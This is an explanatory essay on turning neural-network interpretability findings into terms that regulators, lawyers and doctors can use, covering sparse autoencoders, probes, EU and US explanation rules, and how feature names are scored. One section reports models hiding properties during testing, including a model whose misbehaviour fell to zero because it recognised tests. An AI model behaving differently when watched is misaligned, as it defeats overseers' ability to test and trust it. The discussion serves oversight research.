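# Translating neural-network explanations into expert concepts: faithfulness, completeness and coverage

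## The problem and its technical background

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Researchers describe their findings in engineering terms such as layers, features and circuits. Lawyers, doctors and financial supervisors often have to judge a network's decisions, but they use different terms. They also need to know how much of the network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists translating explanations into experts' terms, with a measure of how much behaviour they account for, as one of the field's two central open problems.

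An imaginary bank screens loan applications with a neural network, and the network refuses an applicant. The bank's engineers find that a handful of internal features raised the refusal score, including feature 4,112 in the ninth layer. A regulator then asks for the reasons for the refusal and how much of the network's behavior those reasons explain. "Feature 4,112 was active" answers neither question. "Her debts are too high for her income" is a reason the regulator can assess, but it is a true reason for the refusal only if feature 4,112 tracks the ratio of debt to income and the refusal depended on that feature. All figures about the bank below are also invented.

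### What engineers find inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies and adds them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. The bank's network might take in forty fields from an application form and output a single refusal score. A large language model works similarly on text, with thousands of neurons in every layer.

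A single neuron usually doesn't stand for a single concept, such as missed payments or heavy debts, because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave a formal account of this packing, known as superposition, in 2022. A feature in this sense is a direction in the space of possible activations. For example, two neurons can hold three features if missed payments point along (1, 0), heavy debts along (−0.5, 0.87) and a recent change of address along (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron changes its value for all three features, so an engineer can learn very little from that value alone. To read a feature, the engineer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. An applicant with only missed payments scores 1 on that feature and −0.5 on the other two, and the network can ignore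 negative scores. An applicant with both missed payments and heavy debts produces (0.5, 0.87) and scores only 0.5 on each, half the proper strength, so the packing works as long as features seldom occur together.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a second network, which engineers train on the activations of the first. For an activation x it computes a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x by adding up the matching directions d:

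x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training reduces the sum ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ). The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the trade-off between lower error and fewer active features. Dictionaries for large language models can contain millions of features, which people or other models then label from the inputs that activate each one. In practice, some reconstruction error always remains, and it has no label.

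When engineers already know which property they are looking for, they can use a simpler tool called a probe. This is a small classifier that they train on labelled examples to read one property, such as "this applicant has missed a payment", from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the decision to refuse the applicant may not depend on it.

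To test for dependence, engineers intervene: they change an internal state and watch the output. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which sets a feature or component to zero, or to its average value. A finer one is activation patching, which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out formally. The engineer runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, say the real application and a copy with the debts removed. The engineer then runs the copy again, but with the value that component k had in the real run put in place of its own. Writing F for the refusal score, the effect of component k is

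Δ(k) = F(copy, with k restored) − F(copy)

Suppose the real application scores 3 and the debt-free copy scores −1. If restoring component k raises the copy's score to 2, then Δ(k) is 3 out of a gap of 4, and k accounts for most of the effect of debt. Engineers repeat this across the network to assemble a circuit, the subset of components and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour. The result depends on how they set up the test. Lan and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen altered input can produce spurious effects, and that scoring with probabilities instead of raw outputs can change how the components rank in importance.

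### From circuit to professional statement

An explanation reaches the regulator in three steps. Engineers extract a set of features or a circuit from the model, describe in technical terms what each part does, and then restate that description in expert concepts, the categories that a profession defines and uses. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from Oxford, divides the later part of this process into four operations: matching each component to a human concept, replacing the concept with the profession's own term, joining the terms into a causal account, and ranking the factors by influence. In its main example, a general practitioner asks why a medical model advised against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. The answer "Neurons 4523 and 4891 in layer 15" doesn't help the doctor. The translated version gives a reason the doctor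 can disagree with: the patient's age triggered a learned association with surgical risk, which outweighed the patient's strong vital signs.

Each step can lose information. Extraction is the first, since an SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained and a circuit omits components whose effect looked small. A subtler failure, which Lan and colleagues list as feature absorption, occurs when a feature that seems to represent a concept doesn't activate on some instances of it because a more specific feature activates instead. If the bank's "missed payment" feature doesn't activate on missed mortgage payments, an explanation based on it will wrongly indicate that a mortgage defaulter's payment record played no part in the refusal.

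The labels people give to neurons and features can also be wrong. If an engineer sees a neuron activate for "patient age 72", Barez points out that it might detect age, risk factors, or just numbers above 50. The engineer can find out by testing cases that separate these possibilities, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. Without such tests, a hospital that removes the supposed age detector to cure an age bias may also remove legitimate risk assessment. The bank has the same difficulty with a feature that could mean "short credit history" or "young", two reasons a regulator would treat very differently.

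The last step, translation into expert concepts, loses whatever the profession has no word for. A debt-to-income ratio has an exact definition, but the network's feature may respond to debt, income and the number of credit cards all at once. A translator then has to choose the nearest term or admit that none matches. An explanation can also use professional vocabulary and still omit the right concept. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the imagined system reports that the model gave too much weight to lung infection and neglected jet lag. Many doctors would first want to know whether the model had accounted for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that long flights make more likely, but the example never mentions it.

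A measurement of one link does not apply to the next. For example, an SAE could reconstruct 95 percent of the variation in a layer's activations even if every label on its features were wrong. It therefore helps to distinguish four properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what produces the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Completeness is how much it includes of everything that matters to the behaviour. Coverage is the fraction of some stated quantity, such as cases or influence, that it accounts for.

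Suppose debts, missed payments and postcode together produced the refusal, and nothing else contributed. Each explanation below has one of the four qualities and largely lacks the other three.

| Explanation | What it has | Why it lacks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "Feature 4,112 raised the refusal score." | Faithfulness | It is true, but it means nothing to the regulator, omits the other causes and accounts for a twentieth of the score. |
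| "Your income is too low for this loan." | Plausibility | The model gave income almost no weight. |
| "All forty fields on your form counted against you." | Completeness | The three real causes are in the list, next to thirty-seven false ones. Nobody would believe it, and it concerns one refusal among thousands. |
| "The model refuses clients of one particular broker." | Coverage | The rule matches 80 percent of refusals, because that broker's clients carry heavy debts. The model never receives the broker's name. |

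### The proposal for mechanistic auditing

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* tries to define what "understanding" a model should mean when a regulator relies on it. The paper sets eight requirements, which its abstract summarises as a division of labour. Domain experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them. Explanations are then translated into expert concepts, with estimates of coverage, and whoever corrects the model must verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects. At the bank, credit specialists would specify that postcode must not drive refusals, and engineers would find out whether it does.

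According to the paper, current methods fail on two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and "faithful translation to domain concepts with quantified coverage". To meet the second, an explanation must describe the model accurately, use domain concepts and quantify its coverage, all at once. An accurate explanation without a coverage figure therefore fails, as does one that misdescribes the model but reports high coverage. The paper also analyses ways for an audit to go wrong, including adversarial evasion and interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look right but fail on closer testing.

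Barez's agenda covers much of the same ground and proposes the same three applications: checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, predicting new capabilities during training, and mapping how capabilities combine. Its experiments have not yet been run. It adds a test of usefulness, in which researchers would plant known errors in a model's predictions and compare how many of them experts catch with the explanation, with no explanation, and with only the model's own account of its reasoning. An explanation that persuades experts to accept a wrong prediction would count as a failure. For the translation step, Barez proposes to measure error detection, comprehension and faithfulness under intervention, but not coverage, so even a successful version of this system would not answer the regulator's question about "how much".

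The division of labour also assumes that experts can rely on the auditors' findings, and Lan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that both had been partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made their results impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no way of knowing that the other contradicted it. These were small networks that did one mathematical operation, and researchers have far more room to disagree about a credit model or a medical assistant.

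Lan and colleagues therefore want the findings themselves to be open to audit. They argue that peer review happens once, while replications, negative results and criticisms accumulate afterwards in forum posts and private messages. They propose a shared platform for this material, guidelines that the community draws from it, and a system for tracing each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their first guidelines are basic: to run the method on a randomised network and confirm that it finds nothing, to report the unfavourable cases, and to follow up any correlation with an intervention. They acknowledge that passing a checklist would not make a finding true.

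### The dispute over internal evidence

All of this effort assumes that testing a model from outside is not enough. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the fullest case for that view. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden objectives, or that its most dangerous capabilities stay within bounds.
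2. Behavioural evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) record only what the model puts out.
3. A model that suppresses a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. A record that fits both models equally well cannot show which of them the tester has, so good test results do not establish absence.
5. Verifying absence therefore takes evidence from inside the model.

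The argument depends most on the third premise, and there is evidence for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracting it during the tests. The rate then rose to about 8 percent. The DeepMind team cautions that in such experiments it is hard to verify that the behaviour was already present and is not a side effect of the intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that training incentives alone can produce such behaviour, without anyone planting it.

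Still, the premise strictly holds only for a model that recognises every test. A model that recognises most tests would eventually miss one, so a large enough set of tests might catch it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.92. That model dates from 2025, and it does not seem safe to assume that later ones will stay below the human score.

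Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests are often adequate, and internal evidence unnecessary, for what they call moderate-consequence properties, including demographic bias and robustness to specified changes. This covers much of the loan case. A regulator worried about postcodes can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and count the refusals, without using an SAE. Such a test shows which changes would have altered the decision, but not what computation produced it or whether the pattern holds for applications unlike the ones tested. The case for looking inside a credit model therefore rests mainly on the demand for reasons, and it is weaker than the case for looking inside a model that may be concealing its aims.

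The claim that inside evidence can show what outside testing cannot needs its own defence. A probe can give correct readings without measuring the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and a developer could train a model to produce favourable readings. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence together: a probe, a patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That is a strong result for the kinds of deception studied, but a probe may miss kinds it was not trained on, so the problem of proving that deception is absent partly returns. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. If a trial of their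 scheme fails, they want governments to ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

Konrad and colleagues raise a different objection, that internal evidence is useful but should not decide whether a model may be deployed. Medical authorities license surgeons without a theory of their cognition. They examine surgeons, limit what they may do, monitor their results and can withdraw their licences. Konrad and colleagues want the same for AI in credit, health and justice, where a deployment would have to meet all six of their conditions before being authorised. (They call the resulting score Verification Coverage, which is unrelated to coverage as used here.) They also cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal representations and how well its output dealt with them. Knowing what a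 model represents is evidently not enough to determine what it will do. But one of the six conditions is that people affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal. Konrad and colleagues think an opaque model can meet this condition, for instance if a refused applicant is told what would have changed the outcome. Giving the applicant the reasons that actually produced the decision would still require translation.

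Google DeepMind's team accepts internal evidence, as its use of the Sonnet case shows, but has doubts about trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that their approximation error "shows no signs of going away". It also could not interpret the error figure, because it was unclear what a smaller but nonzero error would allow anyone to do with the SAE. The same problem applies to every coverage percentage. The team now judges its methods by results on concrete tasks, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected that researchers who insist on a foreseeable benefit are less likely to make fundamental discoveries, and another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. *Workshop on Mechanistic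 Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a workshop at ICML 2026, builds its programme around this debate.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that SAEs did well when the DeepMind team did not know what was going on in a model and needed hypotheses. When the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change, probes and simple changes to the activations did better. This matters for translation because professions have usually defined their concepts already. A bank could therefore begin with a probe for each reason on its list, test by intervention whether the refusals depend on those reasons, and use the SAE to look for influences missing from the list.

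## What lawyers, clinicians and financial regulators ask of an explanation

The reasons a bank lists for refusing credit are expert concepts, like doctors' clinical signs and bank supervisors' categories of risk. What each concept covers depends on how the profession uses it. "Short credit history" is useful to a refused applicant because she can check it against her records and dispute it if it is wrong. A category based on activations in the network's ninth layer might predict refusals better, but she would have no records to check it against.

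Different professions can also want different things from the same model. An insurer might use Barez's imaginary medical model, which advised against surgery for a 72-year-old patient, to decide which operations to pay for. The patient's doctor wants to know whether the recommendation fits this patient, so she looks for anything the model overlooked or weighted too heavily. If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient's lawyer wants a reason to challenge the decision, such as a wrong entry in the medical record or an unlawful use of age. The insurer's regulator, which has little interest in a single patient, wants to know whether the model misjudges surgical risk across thousands of policies and whether it will still work as policyholders get older. The explanation "age raised the estimated risk" is relevant to all three but isn't enough for any of them.

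### Contesting a decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can contest a significant decision that a machine has taken alone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case concerned a woman, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises an earlier ruling as holding that a credit score counts as an automated decision under the GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract.

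Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its credit assessment to CK. The company argued in court that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told her only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. It added nothing after the ruling, but the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had done enough. When CK challenged the council, the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month, so the explanation, though simple and plausible, seemed to describe a different calculation.

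The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

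The CJEU instead compared the language versions of the GDPR, some of which emphasise the usefulness of the information and others its relevance or importance, and held that these meanings complement one another. It concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Because the main purpose of the explanation is to let her state her view and contest the decision, it must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. If the imaginary bank gave the applicant all its network's weights, she would have everything that produced her refusal but could not find anything in it to dispute.

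The Court also held that, at a minimum, CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and that a company cannot withhold an explanation because its calculations are complex. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had reported to CK, the company must explain the difference. The Court added that, for this kind of profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

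That suggestion makes the duty much easier for a company that uses a neural network. The company can find such changes by resubmitting an application with altered entries, as in the postcode test, without looking inside the network. Describing what it "actually applied" is harder. The people who chose a formula's principles can state them, but engineers first have to discover the principles that a trained network applies, because nobody wrote them down.

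The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, and the CJEU did not require this in its answer. A company that claims trade secrecy must instead give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. An expert working for that court could in principle test the explanation against the model, but the CJEU set no standard for such a test.

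The EU's AI Act adds a second right in Article 86, which is reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. This right also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. People can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan, the bank has to explain what part the score played. The article does not expressly require the bank to explain how the system arrived at the score.

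The start date of this right is less clear. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the August 2026 date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could argue that she already has the right because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027.

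The bank could also cite the amended Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed chapter applies, unless they are intended for public authorities or their design later changes significantly. On that reading, a bank that installed its credit model in 2026 and made no significant design changes might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation.

### Giving reasons for refusing credit

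US law has a more specific rule for the bank's situation in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that denies credit to a consumer must give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include every principal one. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

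The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The little information it gives must still be true.

The interpretation describes two methods for choosing the principal reasons. Both assume the lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose the bank used a scorecard with a pass mark of 50, and an applicant scored 48.

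| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who narrowly passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| Card balances | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Employment | 25 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 72 |

The first method compares her with the applicants who narrowly passed. Credit history is then the main reason for the refusal, at 12 points below the average, followed by card balances at 3 points below. Income is not a reason. The second method compares her with all applicants, and income becomes the main reason, at 16 points below. The CFPB accepts either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results. The main reason therefore depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, even when the calculation is simple.

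A neural network does not assign separate points to income and credit history, so engineers have to estimate what each factor contributed before they can make either comparison. They also have no scorecard to check whether their results are "substantially similar".

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A year later, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that used AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not match their actual reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but Regulation B and its official interpretation still stand, and the accuracy requirement has no exception for AI.

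The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which changes the rules on the reasons lenders must give. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules by unintentionally disadvantaging a protected group. Applicants can therefore no longer base a discrimination claim under Regulation B on unequal effects alone, and the lender's stated reasons may matter more as evidence.

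### Supervising a bank's models

Bank supervisors mostly care how a model performs over a whole portfolio. From 2011, US supervisors worked from a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, in a joint revision with the other two federal banking agencies. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) names two parts of validation. Reviewers judge whether a model's design suits its use, which is called a review of conceptual soundness, and compare its predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. For the loan network, a reviewer might ask why a postcode should predict default, and then check whether the applicants the network rated as safe repaid their loans.

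An explanation in expert concepts would help a supervisor assess conceptual soundness. If the supervisor knew that the network relied heavily on the debt-to-income ratio, it could ask what would happen to losses in a recession. It would need to know each concept's share of influence over all decisions, which the reasons for one refusal do not provide.

The agencies do not require such a figure, and their guidance contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, which the agencies expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It would therefore not cover a large language model that read loan applications and wrote recommendations, but it would probably cover the loan network, which applies statistical methods to the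 same applications to produce a numerical estimate. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described that request as planned in July.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has broader rules. Its Guideline E-23 applies to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. The guideline's expectations rise with a model's risk, but it sets no numerical standard for explanations.

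Demanding too much explainability also has drawbacks, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues argue in *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. They point out that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and that strict rules on explainability could keep banks from using models that perform better. They would let banks give up some explainability for performance if other safeguards control the risk, with tighter limits on models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. This trade is reasonable for a supervisor, who can monitor losses and intervene. It helps a refused applicant much less, because she cannot contest her own refusal by learning that the model is accurate on average.

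### Checking a recommendation about a patient

In US medical law, an explanation can determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions is exempt from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. One is that the software is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a network that reads X-rays is a device however good its explanations are.

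The FDA's guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers support the review by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its logic or methods, and the data and studies behind it. The software should also alert the doctor when patient information is missing. Most of this concerns the product in general. It can help a doctor judge whether the developer tested the software on patients like hers, but it may not show her what produced the recommendation she is reading.

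A doctor sometimes doesn't need to know how software arrived at a recommendation. Suppose it recommends a blood thinner and cites a clinical guideline. The doctor can check the guideline against the patient's record, and if it applies, the recommendation is sound. The guideline justifies the recommendation, but it may not explain why the software produced it.

Faithfulness matters when a clinician treats the model's agreement as evidence. Suppose she suspects a blood clot because the patient's leg is swollen, and the model also reports a high risk. If the model relied on blood tests she has not yet seen, its agreement strengthens her case. If it relied on the swelling, its agreement adds very little, because she has already taken the swelling into account. If the model relied on the swelling but an unfaithful explanation mentioned only the blood tests, she would count the swelling twice.

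She also needs to know whether the model left anything out, such as the possible blood clot in Barez's long-flight example.

### What the rules require

None of these instruments requires a coverage figure. They differ in whether an explanation must be faithful and in how much it must include.

| Instrument | Must the explanation be faithful? | How much must it include? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, to the procedure and principles actually applied | The relevant information in concise form, including which personal data the system used |
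| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | Yes, to the factors actually considered or scored | Every principal reason |
| US model-risk guidance (2026) | No enforceable requirement | No enforceable requirement |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | No fixed standard | More for riskier models |
| Bank for International Settlements paper | A proposal, not a rule | Less, if other safeguards control the risk |
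| FDA guidance on decision support | Not expressly | Enough for a professional to review the basis of a recommendation |

Regulation B comes closest to requiring a measure of how much each reason contributed, since a lender has to decide which reasons are large enough to be principal. The CFPB gives no threshold. If a refusal depended equally on all forty fields of the bank's form, four reasons would account for a tenth of it, and it would be unclear whether the lender had left out a principal one. The coverage estimates that *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* calls for would therefore go beyond what these rules now require.

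### A true reason against a useful one

The applicant with 48 points is a difficult case to explain. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she lost 12 points on her credit history, and she can only wait for that to improve. She lost only 3 points on her card balances, but paying them down to that group's average would have raised her score to 51 and got her the loan. The bank could mention both, but suppose it mentions only one.

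BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups in Brussels, recommends EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful, actionable and linked to redress. To make its explanation actionable, the bank would choose the card balances, but under Regulation B it could not omit the credit history. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was an actual reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A letter that mentioned only the card balances would probably also fall short of what the CJEU requires, since the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court's remark about changes in a person's data might still favour including the balances, because a small change in them would have reversed the result.

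If the applicant wants to contest the decision, her credit history is a more useful reason to give than her card balances. She may be able to dispute it even though she can't change it. The bank might have missed an account she opened ten years ago, or the network's "short credit history" feature might be responding to her age. If the bank mentions only her card balances, she may pay them off without learning that there was something to dispute. A supervisor would also want to know about the credit history, because a factor that drives many refusals affects the whole portfolio whether or not applicants can change it.

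The advice about card balances is useful only because she was close to the pass mark. With 17 points for employment instead of 25, she would have scored 40, and the same repayment would have raised that to 43. Her card balances would still have counted against her, but paying them down would not have got her the loan.

The bank should therefore give her two statements, one with the main reasons for the refusal and one with changes that would have led to approval. It can check the changes by rerunning her application with the new figures. To check the reasons when the model is a neural network, the bank's engineers have to establish what the network's features represent and whether the refusal depended on them.

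## Matching internal features to expert concepts

A feature corresponds to an expert concept if it is active exactly when an expert would say the concept is present. In the bank's network, feature 4,112 would correspond to "debts too high for her income" if it activated on every application that a credit officer would describe that way, and on no others. Real features only come close to this, and researchers measure how close in several ways.

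Suppose credit officers read 1,000 applications and find excessive debts in 100 of them. Feature 4,112 activates on 120 applications, including 90 of those 100. Its recall, the share of true cases on which it activates, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its activations that are correct, is 75 percent, because it also activates on 30 applications from people with modest debts but many credit cards. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here.

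Another common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the feature is stronger on a random application with the concept than on a random one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If feature 4,112 is treated as either on or off, its AUC is 0.93. The AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, so it can make a feature look more reliable than it is when the concept is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants had excessive debts and the feature made mistakes at the same rates, its AUC would still be 0.93, but about four in five of its activations would be wrong.

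These measures all use the expert's judgement as the correct answer, so they mean little when experts often disagree about a concept. Establishing that the refusal depended on the feature requires an intervention, even if the match is perfect.

### Two ways to look for a match

Engineers can start from the concepts and search for features that match them. Experts label a set of cases, the engineers run the network on them, and a program measures how well each feature in the SAE's dictionary separates the cases that have the concept from those that don't. This method suits a bank that already has a list of reasons for refusing credit. But in a large dictionary, some features will match the labels by chance. If 65,536 features switched on and off at random, about 64 would agree perfectly with an expert's labels on ten cases. Engineers therefore need many labelled cases, and they have to test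 the chosen feature on cases that weren't used to select it. The search also returns a best feature even when no feature matches the concept well.

The other route starts from the features. Engineers collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what those inputs have in common. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, and it doesn't require experts to label anything in advance. But a dictionary has far more features than experts have time to name, so language models usually do the naming. (Some newer methods skip the dictionary and describe a whole activation in free text.)

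Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) took the second route in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, which studies MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features and had GPT-4o name nearly all of them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o 25 examples that activated the feature strongly and 25 that did not activate it at all. The examples included only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because the researchers doubted that GPT-4o could read the images reliably. A feature that responded to something visible in the X-ray but absent from the text was therefore unlikely to get the right name.

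### How researchers score a name

Researchers usually check a feature's name by giving it to a language model and seeing whether the model can predict where the feature activates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of this test, working with tokens (words or parts of words).

| Method | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
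|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token | Correlation between predicted and actual strength |
| Detection | Sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't | How often it sorts them correctly |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens in a passage fit the name | How often it decides correctly |
| Purity | Rates how well passages fit the name | Whether the feature's strongest activations fall on passages that fit |

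Bouzid and colleagues used detection, and only 288 of the MAIRA-2 features, or 1.8 percent, had names with an F1 score above 0.75, while 46 percent scored below 0.5. Even 0.75 is not very demanding, because about half of the test examples activated the feature. A scoring model that always answered yes would therefore have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Recall was consistently higher than precision, which means the names tended to be too broad. The name "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal" scored 0.96. "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which GPT-4o gave to 17 features and which could describe many radiology reports, scored 0.50.

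A wrong name can also get a high score. Suppose the bank's feature, which could mean "short credit history" or "young", actually responds to youth. The twenty applications that activate it most all have short credit histories, so the naming model labels it "short credit history". The scoring model then predicts correctly on most new applications, because most young applicants have short histories.

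Only unusual applicants would expose the mistake, such as a 50-year-old immigrant with no local credit record, or a 22-year-old whose parents added her to their card when she was a child. A random sample contains few such applicants, and a statistical guarantee based on that sample would cover them just as poorly. Some researchers therefore look for difficult cases on purpose. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 passages per feature on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

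A name can accurately describe a feature without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that human researchers had named in two language models. The researchers had used only 235 different names and had called 101 of the features "plural nouns", though their notes show that some of these activated in algebra and others in scientific writing or code. Ordinary detection cannot measure this difference because the scoring model never has to tell one feature from another. McCann proposes a test in which the model uses the name to choose between a passage that activates the feature and one that activates a close neighbour, but has not yet tried it on real features.

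The test material can also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at fuzzing results for 500 features of the language model GPT-2, which are stored on a public website called Neuronpedia. The software had cut most activating passages so that the feature's strongest token stood exactly in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the name and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked. Averaged over activating and non-activating passages, the rule was right 97.9 percent of the time, while the language models that had read the names were right 83.8 percent of the time. (Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code.)

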